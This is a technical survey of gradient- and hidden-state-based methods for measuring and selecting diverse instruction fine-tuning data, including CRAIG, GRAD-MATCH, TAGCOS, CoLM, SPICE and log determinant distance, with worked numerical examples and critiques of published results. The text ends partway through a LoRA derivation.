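# Measuring the diversity of fine-tuning data in the gradients and hidden states of the model being trained

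## What it means to judge diversity from the model being trained

Model-relative diversity is a measure of how varied a training dataset is, based on the hidden states or gradients of the language model that will train on it, or of a smaller stand-in model. Hidden states are the vectors a model computes as it processes a text, and gradients give the direction in which a training example would move the model's weights. Most diversity measures instead count words, or run each text through a separate model and compare the outputs, so a dataset gets the same score whichever model trains on it.

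### Fine-tuning and the case for varied data

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In instruction fine-tuning, developers then continue training it on instructions paired with responses. Training lowers the loss, which for a response is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the response's tokens. A response therefore has a lower loss when the model assigns its tokens higher probabilities.

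Candidate pools are large and training costs money, so curators often keep only a small part of the pool. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) used subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, a size at which every redundant example takes the place of a useful one.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that link diverse corpora to better performance across tasks and find that diversity can make up for a smaller dataset. Other studies it cites credit diversity with reducing toxic and biased output, or with offsetting the dominance of English. But *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) points to work in which naively mixing instruction datasets made models worse. It attributes this to gradient interference, in which examples from different tasks push the same weights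 in conflicting directions. Because this explanation is about the model, counting distinct words in the data can't confirm or refute it.

### Word statistics and external encoders

The older measures use only the wording of the text. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for runs of n words, and Self-BLEU scores how much each text overlaps with the others in the set. None of these measures detects paraphrase, so two sentences with the same meaning but no shared words count as maximally different.

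The now popular alternative is an external encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. A formula then reduces the vectors to one number. Su and colleagues found 21 such formulas in the literature, some of them the same computation under different names. They tested the formulas on sequences of datasets that varied in only one component of diversity: the number of categories, how evenly the data was spread across them, or the distance between them. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did well on simulated vectors, but its correlation with the true ordering fell to roughly half on Wikipedia sentences. No formula did best on all three components.

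The choice of encoder also affects the measurement. When the same team swapped one semantic encoder for another, mean pairwise distance went from weak to reasonable at detecting changes in the number of categories, on the same sentences. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 machine-written essays on the same topics. With a semantic encoder, the two sets had similar Vendi scores (defined below), 89.0 against 83.8. With an encoder trained to capture style, the scores were 3.3 against 1.57, so the human essays came out about twice as varied.

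The choice of encoder determines which kinds of difference count. For a collection of essays, it is reasonable to leave that choice to the user. But training data is meant to change a particular model, so two examples could count as different based on how differently they change that model, rather than how differently they read.

Sentences with similar embeddings can have dissimilar gradients, and Sridharan and colleagues tried to show this directly. They took 500 pairs of sentences from a benchmark of semantic similarity and measured how similar each pair's input embeddings and gradients were on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Embedding similarity predicted gradient similarity poorly. This is modest evidence, since the pairs are ordinary sentences rather than instructions with responses, and the result is a scatter plot on a single old model. Their training experiment is stronger evidence.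 They split a mix of finance, fiction, code and mathematics into clusters, trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) on each cluster, and routed every test question to one adapter. Llama 2 7B reached 59.1% accuracy on the mix with gradient-based clusters, compared with 53.3% with embedding-based ones. The gradient clusters also cut across the labelled subjects, and one of them combined programming words ("function", "return") with words about prices and calculation. However, the two pipelines also form clusters in different ways, so the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to the representation alone.

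### Hidden states and per-example gradients

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. To get one vector for a whole example, researchers usually average the token vectors or take the last one. RDS+, one of the methods Nayak and colleagues compare, takes a mean weighted by position. This procedure involves no training, and the resulting vector describes how the model represents the example but not what the model would learn from it.

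The per-example gradient is a vector that points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient has one entry for every trainable weight, so a model with seven billion trainable weights has a gradient with seven billion entries.

Gradients have a claim on the question of diversity that embeddings lack, and it comes from a short derivation. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, set it out for a method they call TracIn. Influence here means the change in loss on some test data caused by training on a given example. Let w be the current weights, z a training example, z′ a test example and ℓ the loss. One step of gradient descent on z, with step size η, gives new weights

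w′ = w − η ∇ℓ(w, z).

For a small step, a first-order expansion approximates the new loss on z′:

ℓ(w′, z′) ≈ ℓ(w, z′) + ∇ℓ(w, z′) · (w′ − w).

Putting the first line into the second gives

ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(w, z′) · ∇ℓ(w, z).

The left side is the fall in loss on z′, and the right side is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. Training on z lowers the loss on z′ if the gradients point the same way, leaves it unchanged to first order if they are at right angles, and raises it if they point in opposing directions.

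The expression is also symmetric, so training on z helps with z′ exactly as much as training on z′ would help with z. The gradient inner products across a dataset therefore measure how much each example would teach the model about every other. Two examples with the same gradient have the same first-order effect on every possible test question, however different their text is. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from influence to diversity. It proposes that when nobody knows which test questions will matter, training gradients that spread over many directions should cover more of them. The derivation does not prove this, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis to test.

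One of the derivation's two assumptions is that the step is small, because the terms dropped from the expansion matter more for larger steps. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a network of 240,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978. This is strong evidence that the approximation holds for single steps in a very small model, but much weaker evidence that it holds over a whole fine-tuning run, where the gradients change as the weights do.

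The other assumption is plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Batches are easier to account for than the optimiser, because a batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients and its effect can be divided among them. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update using the history of past gradients, so the weights no longer move straight along the gradient of z. The expansion still holds, but the formula has to use the actual update in place of that gradient. LESS, a gradient-based method in the comparison by Nayak and colleagues, makes this replacement for the training examples but keeps the ordinary gradient for the target examples, so the formula is no longer symmetric between the two.

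Another choice is whether to keep the gradients' lengths. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes Grad-Dot, the raw inner product, from Grad-Cos, the cosine similarity, which first scales every gradient to length one. The derivation gives Grad-Dot, but this measure lets a few high-loss examples dominate. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified examples appeared as strong influences on many unrelated test items, and filtered them out. Grad-Cos prevents this, but it counts an example that would barely move the model as much as one that would move it a great deal.

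### How the two spaces relate

Hidden states and gradients are compatible descriptions, because the hidden state is one of the factors multiplied to give the gradient. This is easiest to see in the model's last layer.

The last layer multiplies the final hidden state h by a weight matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into a vector of probabilities p. Suppose the correct next token is y, and write e for the vector with a 1 in the place of y and 0 elsewhere. The prediction error is δ = p − e. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is the outer product δhᵀ, a table in which each entry is one element of the error times one element of the hidden state. For two examples, the inner product of the gradients splits in two:

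⟨δhᵀ, δ′h′ᵀ⟩ = (δ · δ′)(h · h′).

Gradient similarity is error similarity times hidden-state similarity. The split also holds for cosines, since the lengths factor in the same way.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.25 to each of four possible next tokens after a prompt. Two training examples share this prompt, but one continues with the first token and the other with the second. Their hidden states at that point are identical, so the cosine between them is 1. The errors are (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). Their inner product is −0.25 and each has a squared length of 0.75, so their cosine is −1/3. The examples are therefore duplicates in hidden-state space even though their gradients conflict and a step on one raises the loss on the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the negative sign for any number of equally likely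 tokens.

So gradients depend on both the answer and what the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the error at that token is −0.01 and the gradient is nearly zero. If the probability is 0.01, the error is −0.99. The same example can therefore produce a large gradient for a weak model and almost none for a strong one, or for the same model later in training, whereas an external encoder would give it the same vector every time.

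In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) write the last-layer gradient of a response with more than one token as the average, over its tokens, of error times hidden state. The inner product of two such gradients is the average of error similarity times hidden-state similarity over every pairing of a token in one response with a token in the other. This only approximately equals average error similarity times average hidden-state similarity, and the approximation worsens as errors vary more from token to token. Errors vary a lot in ordinary text, since nearly every position has a different correct token.

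Still, the signal seems to reflect something about reasoning. Zheng and colleagues compared the model's correct answers with an expert's on six mathematics problems that can each be solved by several methods. They represented each answer as a compact vector built from last-layer gradients and hidden states. Mean similarity to the expert's answer was 0.45 for answers that used the expert's method and 0.13 for correct answers that used another. Six problems is a small sample, but differences in surface wording would not obviously produce a gap of that size.

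The same algebra holds below the last layer. *Backward Lens* (2024) shows that the gradient of any weight matrix in a language model is the outer product of that layer's input and an error vector passed back from the layers above. The similarity between two full gradients is therefore the sum, over all the matrices, of input similarity times error similarity. A measure built on hidden states keeps the input factor and drops the error. It still captures some information about the response, because the model also computes hidden states for the response tokens, but it cannot show whether the model gave the response a low probability.

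### From vectors to a single number

Full gradients are too large to store for thousands of examples, so researchers shorten them by random projection, multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries. Garima and colleagues show that inner products between the shortened vectors equal those between the full gradients on average. The error shrinks as the number of rows grows.

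The next step is the kernel matrix, a table of the similarities between every pair of examples in the dataset. With vectors scaled to length one, each entry is a cosine and the diagonal is all ones. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn this table into a count. For n examples, divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which measure how much of the dataset lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. Ecologists summarise such shares by the exponential of their entropy, and the Vendi score does the same:

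Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The result can be read as the effective number of distinct examples. It is 1 if all the examples are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of zero.

Suppose four examples have unit gradients, three pointing along one axis and one along a perpendicular axis. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is about 0.56 and the score, which is its exponential, is about 1.75. If two examples lie along each axis, the nonzero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is exactly 2. Both datasets contain two kinds of example, but the first scores lower because its split is uneven.

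The score depends on the proportions of the gradients, not on how many there are. Thirty gradients along one axis and ten along the other still give 1.75. Adding six examples of the common kind to the original four makes the split nine to one, and the score drops to about 1.38, even though no examples were removed.

A Vendi score on gradients counts the directions a dataset spans, without regard to sign. Two exactly opposite gradients lie along a single axis, so their eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and their Vendi score is 1, the same as for two identical gradients. Under the influence formula, however, a copy reinforces the first example, while an example with the opposite gradient undoes it.

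### Three choices that studies mix

Measuring diversity from the model being trained involves a representation of the data, a formula and a use for the measurement. Published comparisons often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a result.

The representation is the vector that stands for each example. It can be an embedding from an external encoder, a hidden state or a gradient. Friedman and Dieng deliberately leave this choice open in their Vendi formula, which accepts any similarity function that meets a few mathematical conditions. If a study compares gradients scored with the Vendi formula to encoder embeddings scored with mean pairwise distance, gradients might do better because of the formula rather than the representation. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Vendi formula to an external encoder's embeddings as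 well as to gradients (G-Vendi). On two synthetic sets of mathematics problems, one more varied in its patterns of reasoning and the other in its topics and phrasing, the two representations gave opposite rankings.

Even with the same representation, the choice of formula can change whether one dataset counts as more diverse than another. In the four-gradient example, the Vendi score is higher for the even split. The determinant of the kernel matrix, another common summary, is zero for both datasets, so it doesn't distinguish them. As Friedman and Dieng note, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero.

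A diversity measure can be used to score a whole dataset, for instance to decide which of two to train on, or to select examples from a pool. Selection also requires an algorithm, and the choice of algorithm affects the results. Nayak and colleagues kept the gradient representation fixed and varied only the selection rule. On Llama 2 7B, a rule that took the candidates most similar to any target example gave the highest loss on three of five tasks.

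A measure also has to be more reliable for selecting data than for scoring it, because selection favors whatever the measure rates highly. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of training images and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss, which for a single gradient step is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. More than 80% of the wrong labels fell in the top fifth of the ranking, so a curator who picked the examples with the largest gradients would have picked most of the errors early.

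## Choosing a subset that reproduces the full dataset's gradient: from CRAIG to TAGCOS

The early methods for selecting training data by its gradients date from 2019 to 2021, and most of their tests used image classifiers. BADGE searches for a batch whose gradients point in many directions, while CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH search for a small subset whose combined gradient equals that of the whole dataset. Matching the whole dataset's gradient doesn't guarantee that the subset keeps the dataset's variety, because a subset can match the average exactly and still leave out a whole kind of example.

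### Spreading gradients out: BADGE

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, designed BADGE for active learning, where the researcher must choose which unlabelled examples to label. BADGE treats the model's prediction as the label and takes the gradient of the last layer only. No other label would give a shorter gradient, so the gradient's length is a cautious estimate of how much the example could change the model.

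BADGE then draws examples one at a time. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch, which favors long gradients and ones unlike those already chosen. Ash and colleagues also tried a determinantal point process (DPP), which draws a batch with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of inner products between its gradients. The DPP gave almost the same accuracy but took much longer.

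Across three network designs, seven datasets and batches of 100 to 10,000 examples, BADGE generally did as well as the best alternative or better. One alternative chose examples with spread-out hidden states instead of spread-out gradients. On harder data it often did worse than random choice unless the network was convolutional, a design suited to images. Ash and colleagues' explanation is that the other networks' hidden states weren't meaningful enough to measure distances in. This method also used a different rule for picking examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using hidden states instead of gradients.

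### Matching the average: CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, set out the gradient-matching objective for a method they call CRAIG. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i in the dataset V. The aim is to find a small subset S, with a weight γⱼ for each of its members, that makes this error small:

‖ Σᵢ∈V gᵢ − Σⱼ∈S γⱼ gⱼ ‖.

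If the error is small, the weighted subset is a coreset, and a training step on it moves the model almost exactly as a step on the full dataset would, with a fraction of the computation.

Finding the best subset is computationally infeasible for large datasets, so CRAIG minimises an upper bound on the error. It assigns every example to a representative in S. Swapping an example's gradient for its representative's gradient introduces an error equal to the distance between them, and the total error can't exceed the sum of those distances:

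error ≤ Σᵢ∈V minⱼ∈S ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖.

The representatives that minimise this sum are medoids, the most central examples of clusters in gradient space. Each one's weight is the number of examples it represents. Finding them is a facility location problem, like choosing where to put a few warehouses so that customers are near one. Adding examples has diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that an example helps a subset no more than it would help a smaller subset contained in it. A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the most helpful example, therefore gets close to the best answer. CRAIG sped up the training of logistic regression by up to six times and of neural networks by up to three, with practically the same final loss.

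*GRAD-MATCH* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) minimises the error itself, plus a penalty on large weights. To reduce computation, it uses last-layer gradients and chooses a new subset only every 20 passes through the data. On ImageNet, a variant that trains first on all the images and then on 30% of them trained a ResNet-18 about three times as fast as full training, with accuracy 1.3 points lower.

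### Matching pursuit on five gradients

GRAD-MATCH solves its problem with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy procedure that builds up a target vector piece by piece. The target here is the dataset's mean gradient, and the remainder is the part of it that the chosen examples do not yet reproduce. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the inner product of every candidate gradient with the remainder, and add the candidate with the largest absolute value.
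2. Refit the weights of all the chosen examples so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the target.
3. Subtract that sum from the target to get the new remainder.

The procedure stops when the subset is full or the remainder is small enough.

Suppose five examples, A to E, have two-dimensional gradients. A to D are common material whose gradients point roughly along the first axis, while E is rare and its gradient points along the second. The mean of the five gradients is (3.2, 0.2), and for simplicity there is no penalty on the weights.

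| Example | Gradient | Inner product with the mean, (3.2, 0.2) | Inner product with the remainder after round one, (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 16.0 | 0 |
| B | (3, 2) | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| C | (4, −1) | 12.6 | −0.2 |
| D | (4, −1) | 12.6 | −0.2 |
| E | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first round, A has the largest inner product. Its best weight is 16/25 = 0.64, which reproduces (3.2, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.2). In the second round, B has the largest inner product. The refitted weights are 0.58 for A and 0.1 for B, and

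0.58 × (5, 0) + 0.1 × (3, 2) = (3.2, 0.2).

The remainder is now zero, so the procedure stops with two examples out of five.

The same pair shows how loose CRAIG's bound can be. The distances from C and D to A, and from E to B, add up to about 6.0, although the true error is zero. Because the bound adds up distances, it doesn't account for errors in different directions that can cancel.

### Why a matched average is not a diverse subset

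A and B reproduce the average exactly, without E. A with a weight of 0.64 and E with a weight of 0.2 also give (3.2, 0.2). Both pairs get a perfect score on the matching objective, although only the second includes the rare kind of example. Matching pursuit chose B over E because B's gradient is longer.

Dropping rare material changes the mean gradient even less in a large dataset. One example among n contributes 1/n of its gradient to the mean, so leaving out a behavior that makes up one example in a thousand shifts the mean by about a thousandth of that behavior's gradient. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) calls gradient-matching methods "training-surrogate" selectors because they choose data to imitate a training step.

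Leaving out E does no harm at the first step, because A and B move the model exactly as the full dataset would and so have the same effect on E's loss. It does harm later, once the gradients have changed. Suppose training shrinks the gradients of A to D to a tenth of their length, because the model has mostly learned them, while E's stays the same. The full dataset's mean is now (0.32, 0.2), and all of the movement along the second axis comes from E. With their old weights, A and B give (0.32, 0.02), which is a tenth of the full dataset's movement along that axis. A and E, also with their old weights, still give (0.32, 0.2).

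Choosing a new subset during training, as GRAD-MATCH does, reduces this problem. *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit* (2024) instead matches the gradient at several points along the training run. Both approaches still match an average gradient. When Killamsetty and colleagues tested GRAD-MATCH on image data with some classes cut by 90%, they matched the gradient of a clean validation set because the training data was biased. This requires a validation set in which the rare classes are already properly represented.

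Clustering the gradients before matching them requires no such set. With two clusters, A to D form one, with mean (4, 0), and E forms the other. Matching each cluster's mean separately selects A with a weight of 0.8 and E with a weight of 1. Multiplying those weights by the clusters' shares of the data, four fifths and one fifth, gives 0.64 and 0.2, the pair that matches the average and keeps E.

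### TAGCOS: clustering a million instructions

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *TAGCOS*, applied this idea to instruction tuning. They pooled 1,068,549 examples from 17 datasets (the paper also gives the number as 18) and selected 5% of them, about 53,000, without knowing the test tasks. They say they clustered the examples because selecting from the whole pool could take too much from some domains and too little from others.

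The first of the method's three stages is to compute the gradients. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for four passes over a random 5% of the pool, using LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. This warm-up provides checkpoints and the gradient history that the Adam optimiser needs. They then computed the update Adam would make to the LoRA weights for each example in the pool, and used random projection to reduce each update to 8,192 numbers.

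The second stage groups these vectors into 100 clusters with k-means. The third runs matching pursuit within each cluster, with the cluster's mean as the target. Each cluster's quota is proportional to its size, so a cluster with 2% of the pool supplies 2% of the subset.

Proportional quotas give rare material limited protection. A behavior with its own cluster keeps its share of the data but does not get a larger one. With 100 clusters, the average cluster holds over 10,000 examples, so a behavior with a few hundred would probably share a cluster with something more common, and matching that cluster's mean gradient could still drop the rarer behavior. The published pseudocode also returns the chosen examples without their weights, so ordinary training on them does not exactly reproduce the matched average.

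To test the subset, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on it and measured performance on TydiQA (question answering in 11 languages), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks). They compared the results with those from random selection and from selection by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Three other baselines grouped the examples into clusters, using either embeddings from an external encoder (BERT), Llama's own hidden states or gradients, and selected the examples nearest each cluster's centre.

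| Selection of 5% | TydiQA | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.08 | 46.90 | 41.39 | 46.79 |
| Highest perplexity | 51.58 | 45.68 | 38.15 | 45.13 |
| Lowest perplexity | 51.66 | 46.89 | 40.74 | 46.43 |
| Nearest to centre, BERT | 50.05 | 47.16 | 39.91 | 45.70 |
| Nearest to centre, Llama hidden states | 52.72 | 46.07 | 39.07 | 45.95 |
| Nearest to centre, gradients | 38.83 | 48.73 | 41.48 | 43.01 |
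| Matching pursuit without clusters | 53.64 | 46.10 | 40.47 | 46.74 |
| TAGCOS | 52.78 | 48.01 | 44.26 | 48.35 |
| Full dataset | 51.44 | 52.96 | 44.35 | 49.58 |

TAGCOS has the best average of the 5% subsets, 1.56 points above random selection, with most of the gain on BBH. The full dataset still scores almost five points higher on MMLU. The paper claims that TAGCOS performs best on all tasks, but matching pursuit without clusters scored higher on TydiQA, and the gradient version of the nearest-to-centre rule scored higher on MMLU. The paper also lists an average of 46.82 for matching pursuit without clusters, but the three scores average 46.74, slightly below random selection.

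The three nearest-to-centre baselines use the same selection rule and differ only in representation, so they are the most direct evidence here on whether to use the model's own vectors, but the results are inconclusive. Gradients were the best of the three on MMLU and BBH but scored about 14 points lower than hidden states on TydiQA, and hidden states beat the external encoder by only a quarter of a point on average. All three did worse than random selection. Keeping the gradients but replacing the nearest-to-centre rule with TAGCOS's raised the average by more than five points.

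The ablations suggest that TAGCOS's gain over random selection is fragile. With 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 clusters, the averages were 47.25, 46.48, 48.30, 48.35 and 47.44. This spread is wider than TAGCOS's lead over random selection, and 20 clusters did worse than random. The headline result uses 100 clusters, the best of these settings on the same three benchmarks. Taking checkpoints from the whole warm-up run, rather than only from before convergence, lowered the average to 46.61. Enlarging the subset to 25% of the pool raised the average by only 0.12 points.

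Zhang and colleagues also claim that the chosen data helps other models, but they tested this only on Mistral 7B. Trained on the subset chosen with Llama's gradients, Mistral averaged 60.38, compared with 58.47 for a random subset. The gain was 3.9 points on TydiQA, 1.4 on BBH and less than half a point on MMLU. This supports transfer between two models of similar size, but there was no comparison with a subset chosen using Mistral's own gradients, so it isn't clear how much the choice of model matters. If Llama's gradients work just as well for Mistral as Mistral's own, they may reflect properties of the data that depend little on the model.

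### CoLM: keeping the small sources

*Mini-batch Coresets for Memory-efficient Language Model Training on Data Mixtures* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined how gradient matching affects small data sources. During training, its method, CoLM, saves memory by drawing a large random batch and training on a smaller batch picked from it.

The CoLM paper proves, under assumptions about how densely the gradients cluster, that medoids chosen from a random batch are very likely to be typical examples of a source if the source is large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover small sources, which have only a few examples in any batch. An atypical example teaches the model little about the rest of its source, so CoLM keeps every small-source example in the large batch and picks medoids only from the large sources. It counts a source as small if it has fewer examples than the average source.

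Nguyen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, on MathInstruct, which has about 260,000 mathematics problems from 14 sources, the largest nearly 300 times the size of the smallest. They trained on batches of 64 examples chosen from 128. Averaged over six benchmarks, random batches of 64 gave 50.1% accuracy, and choosing medoids alone gave 51.5%. Also keeping all the examples from small sources raised accuracy to 54.6%. Selecting separately within each large source and adjusting the gradients for Adam raised it further to 56.6%, above the 55.3% from random batches of 256.

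So protecting the small sources improved accuracy by about twice as much as matching the gradient did. This fits the argument that an average gives too little weight to rare material. A simpler explanation is that keeping every small-source example while halving the batch doubles those sources' share of training, which might help even with no gradients involved. A run that kept the small sources and picked the rest at random would separate the two explanations, but the main ablation doesn't include one.

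CoLM needs to know which source each example comes from. When a dataset has no source labels, Nguyen and colleagues cluster the hidden states of the model being trained and treat each cluster as a source. On three classification tasks, this raised average accuracy from 74.2% with random batches of the same size to 78.7%. Clusters from an already fine-tuned model gave 81.0%, which suggests that hidden states group examples better once the model has learned something about the task.

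Other attempts to match gradients within a batch have been less successful. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) used matching pursuit on last-layer gradients to choose which examples in a batch to train on, but this did not bring the hoped-for benefit.

### SPICE: rewarding new directions, penalising conflict

More recent work puts the range of directions into the objective itself. *GRAFT* (2025) first picks examples that cover the space of features in a batch, then checks how well their gradient agrees with the batch's. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, start from a quantity with no target average at all:

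F(S) = log det(I + α Σⱼ∈S gⱼgⱼᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive constant. The sum is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how much the examples reveal about the model's weights. F rises most when a new gradient is long and points in a direction the chosen ones do not cover. In the toy set, with α = 1, the first choice is A, and then B adds 1.68 and E adds 0.69. If every gradient had length one, E would add the most. So an objective that rewards range can also pass over a rare example whose gradient is short.

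SPICE subtracts a conflict penalty from each candidate's gain in F. The penalty applies when the candidate's gradient points against the mean gradient of the examples already chosen, and it grows as the two become more directly opposed. Chang and colleagues argue that conflict makes the gain from each new example shrink faster. However, their theorem bounds the loss of gain by squared inner products, and F, like the Vendi score, does not depend on sign, so opposed and aligned gradients reduce the information gained by the same amount. The case for penalising only opposed gradients therefore depends on the experiments.

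Those experiments used 97,500 examples of mathematics, code and general instructions, with a budget of 10%. Qwen2 7B averaged 58.0 over eight benchmarks when trained on SPICE's selection, 56.4 on the full dataset, 55.5 on a random 10%, and 55.9 on a subset chosen greedily by Fisher information without the penalty. On Llama 2 7B, SPICE's lead over the full dataset was much smaller, 31.1 against 30.8 (the paper prints this as a gain of 1.8). Chang and colleagues chose these older models to limit the risk that the benchmarks had leaked into pretraining. Selections transferred less well between models than in the TAGCOS test. A small model in the style of Llama 2 was noticeably worse at selecting data for Qwen2 than a small Qwen2 model was.

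The most diverse subset in the Qwen2 comparison was chosen with a DPP. It was more diverse than SPICE's subset on both of Chang and colleagues' diversity measures, but the model trained on it averaged 57.0, a point lower than the model trained on SPICE's.

### Little evidence on alignment data

The main experiments with TAGCOS, CoLM and SPICE measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and language understanding, but not refusals or harmful answers. The closest benchmark is TruthfulQA, one of the eight used with SPICE, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 2 scored 43.5 after training on the full dataset, 40.3 with SPICE's subset and 40.0 with a random one. All the other selection methods also scored below the full dataset, so the drop seems to come from using less data rather than from any particular method. Qwen2 showed no such drop.

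This leaves a gap, because safety examples often have little effect on an average. A few hundred refusals in a million instructions, for example, would barely change the mean gradient. Their gradients may also conflict with the majority's, since they train the model to decline while most of the data trains it to comply. SPICE's penalty would then make them less likely to be selected. A direct test would mix a known number of refusals into a large pool, select 5% of it with each method, and count how many refusals are selected and how many harmful requests the trained model still declines.

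## Log determinant distance: a gradient measure tested on nine instruction datasets

The determinant of a kernel matrix can be used to score a whole dataset as well as to help choose examples. In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such a score, called log determinant distance (LDD), from the gradients of the model to be trained. They then tested whether it predicts how well that model follows instructions after training. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) presented the work under the same title at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

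### The determinant as a volume

Wang and colleagues select data with a determinantal point process (DPP), which, as in the BADGE tests, gives each subset a probability proportional to the determinant of its kernel matrix. This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the subset's vectors span, which is a parallelogram for two vectors, a slanted box for three, and the equivalent in more dimensions for larger sets. For two vectors of length one with cosine c, the kernel matrix has ones on its diagonal and c elsewhere, so the determinant is 1 − c², the square of the parallelogram's area. The area is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and shrinks to 0 as they approach the same direction.

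Plain cosines stop working for large datasets. Vectors with 4,096 entries have at most 4,096 independent directions, so any larger set of them is flat in some direction and has a determinant of zero. Wang and colleagues wanted to score 50,000 examples with vectors of that length. They therefore used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the constant γ. The determinant is then above zero as long as no two vectors are identical. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so the similarity still depends only on the cosine.

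The RBF kernel also places opposite gradients farthest apart, so unlike a Vendi score on cosines, it distinguishes an opposite gradient from a copy.

### LDD worked by hand

LDD compares a dataset's kernel matrix L with the kernel matrix R of a reference set of the same size N:

LDD = (1/N) log(det R / det L).

The reference set consists of vectors drawn at random from the surface of a sphere. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all pairs of such vectors are close to perpendicular. A lower LDD means a more diverse dataset. Multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies both determinants by the same factor, so LDD stays the same.

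Take a dataset of two examples whose gradients have a cosine of 0.9, with γ = 1, the value Wang and colleagues used for gradients. The squared distance is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the similarity is k = exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and the determinant is 1 − k² = 0.330. For two reference vectors at right angles, the similarity is exp(−2) = 0.135 and the determinant is 0.982. This gives

LDD = ½ log(0.982 / 0.330) = 0.55.

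| Cosine between the two gradients | Similarity k | det L | LDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.865 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.819 | 0.330 | 0.55 |
| 1 (exact duplicates) | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| −1 (exact opposites) | 0.018 | 0.9997 | −0.01 |

LDD rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the examples get closer together, so near-duplicates dominate it. The negative value in the last row conflicts with Wang and colleagues' statement that LDD is never below zero. That statement assumes the reference set is as diverse as possible, and random vectors fall slightly short of that.

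### Greedy selection

Like CRAIG, the method uses a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the example that gives the highest log determinant. Suppose it has chosen example A and must now choose between B, whose gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with A's, and C, whose gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with A's. Adding B changes the log determinant by log 0.330 = −1.11 and adding C by log 0.865 = −0.15, so the algorithm picks C.

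If the selection algorithm runs until no examples are left, these changes add up to log det L. LDD can therefore be computed by running the algorithm once on the dataset and once on the reference set, then averaging the gap between the two sequences of changes. In a redundant dataset, the gap widens early because most of the remaining examples are close to one already chosen.

Dividing by N makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of size. A small sample contains fewer near neighbours than a large sample from the same source, so it will tend to get a lower LDD.

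### LoRA as a compression device

For instruction data, each example's vector is the gradient of the average log-probability of the response's tokens. Wang and colleagues shorten it with two random projections, and the first uses LoRA in an unusual way. LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input z produces the output

h = Wz + BAz.

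At initialisation A is random and B is zero, so the adapter has no effect on the output yet. By the chain rule,

gradient for B = (gradient for W) × Aᵀ.

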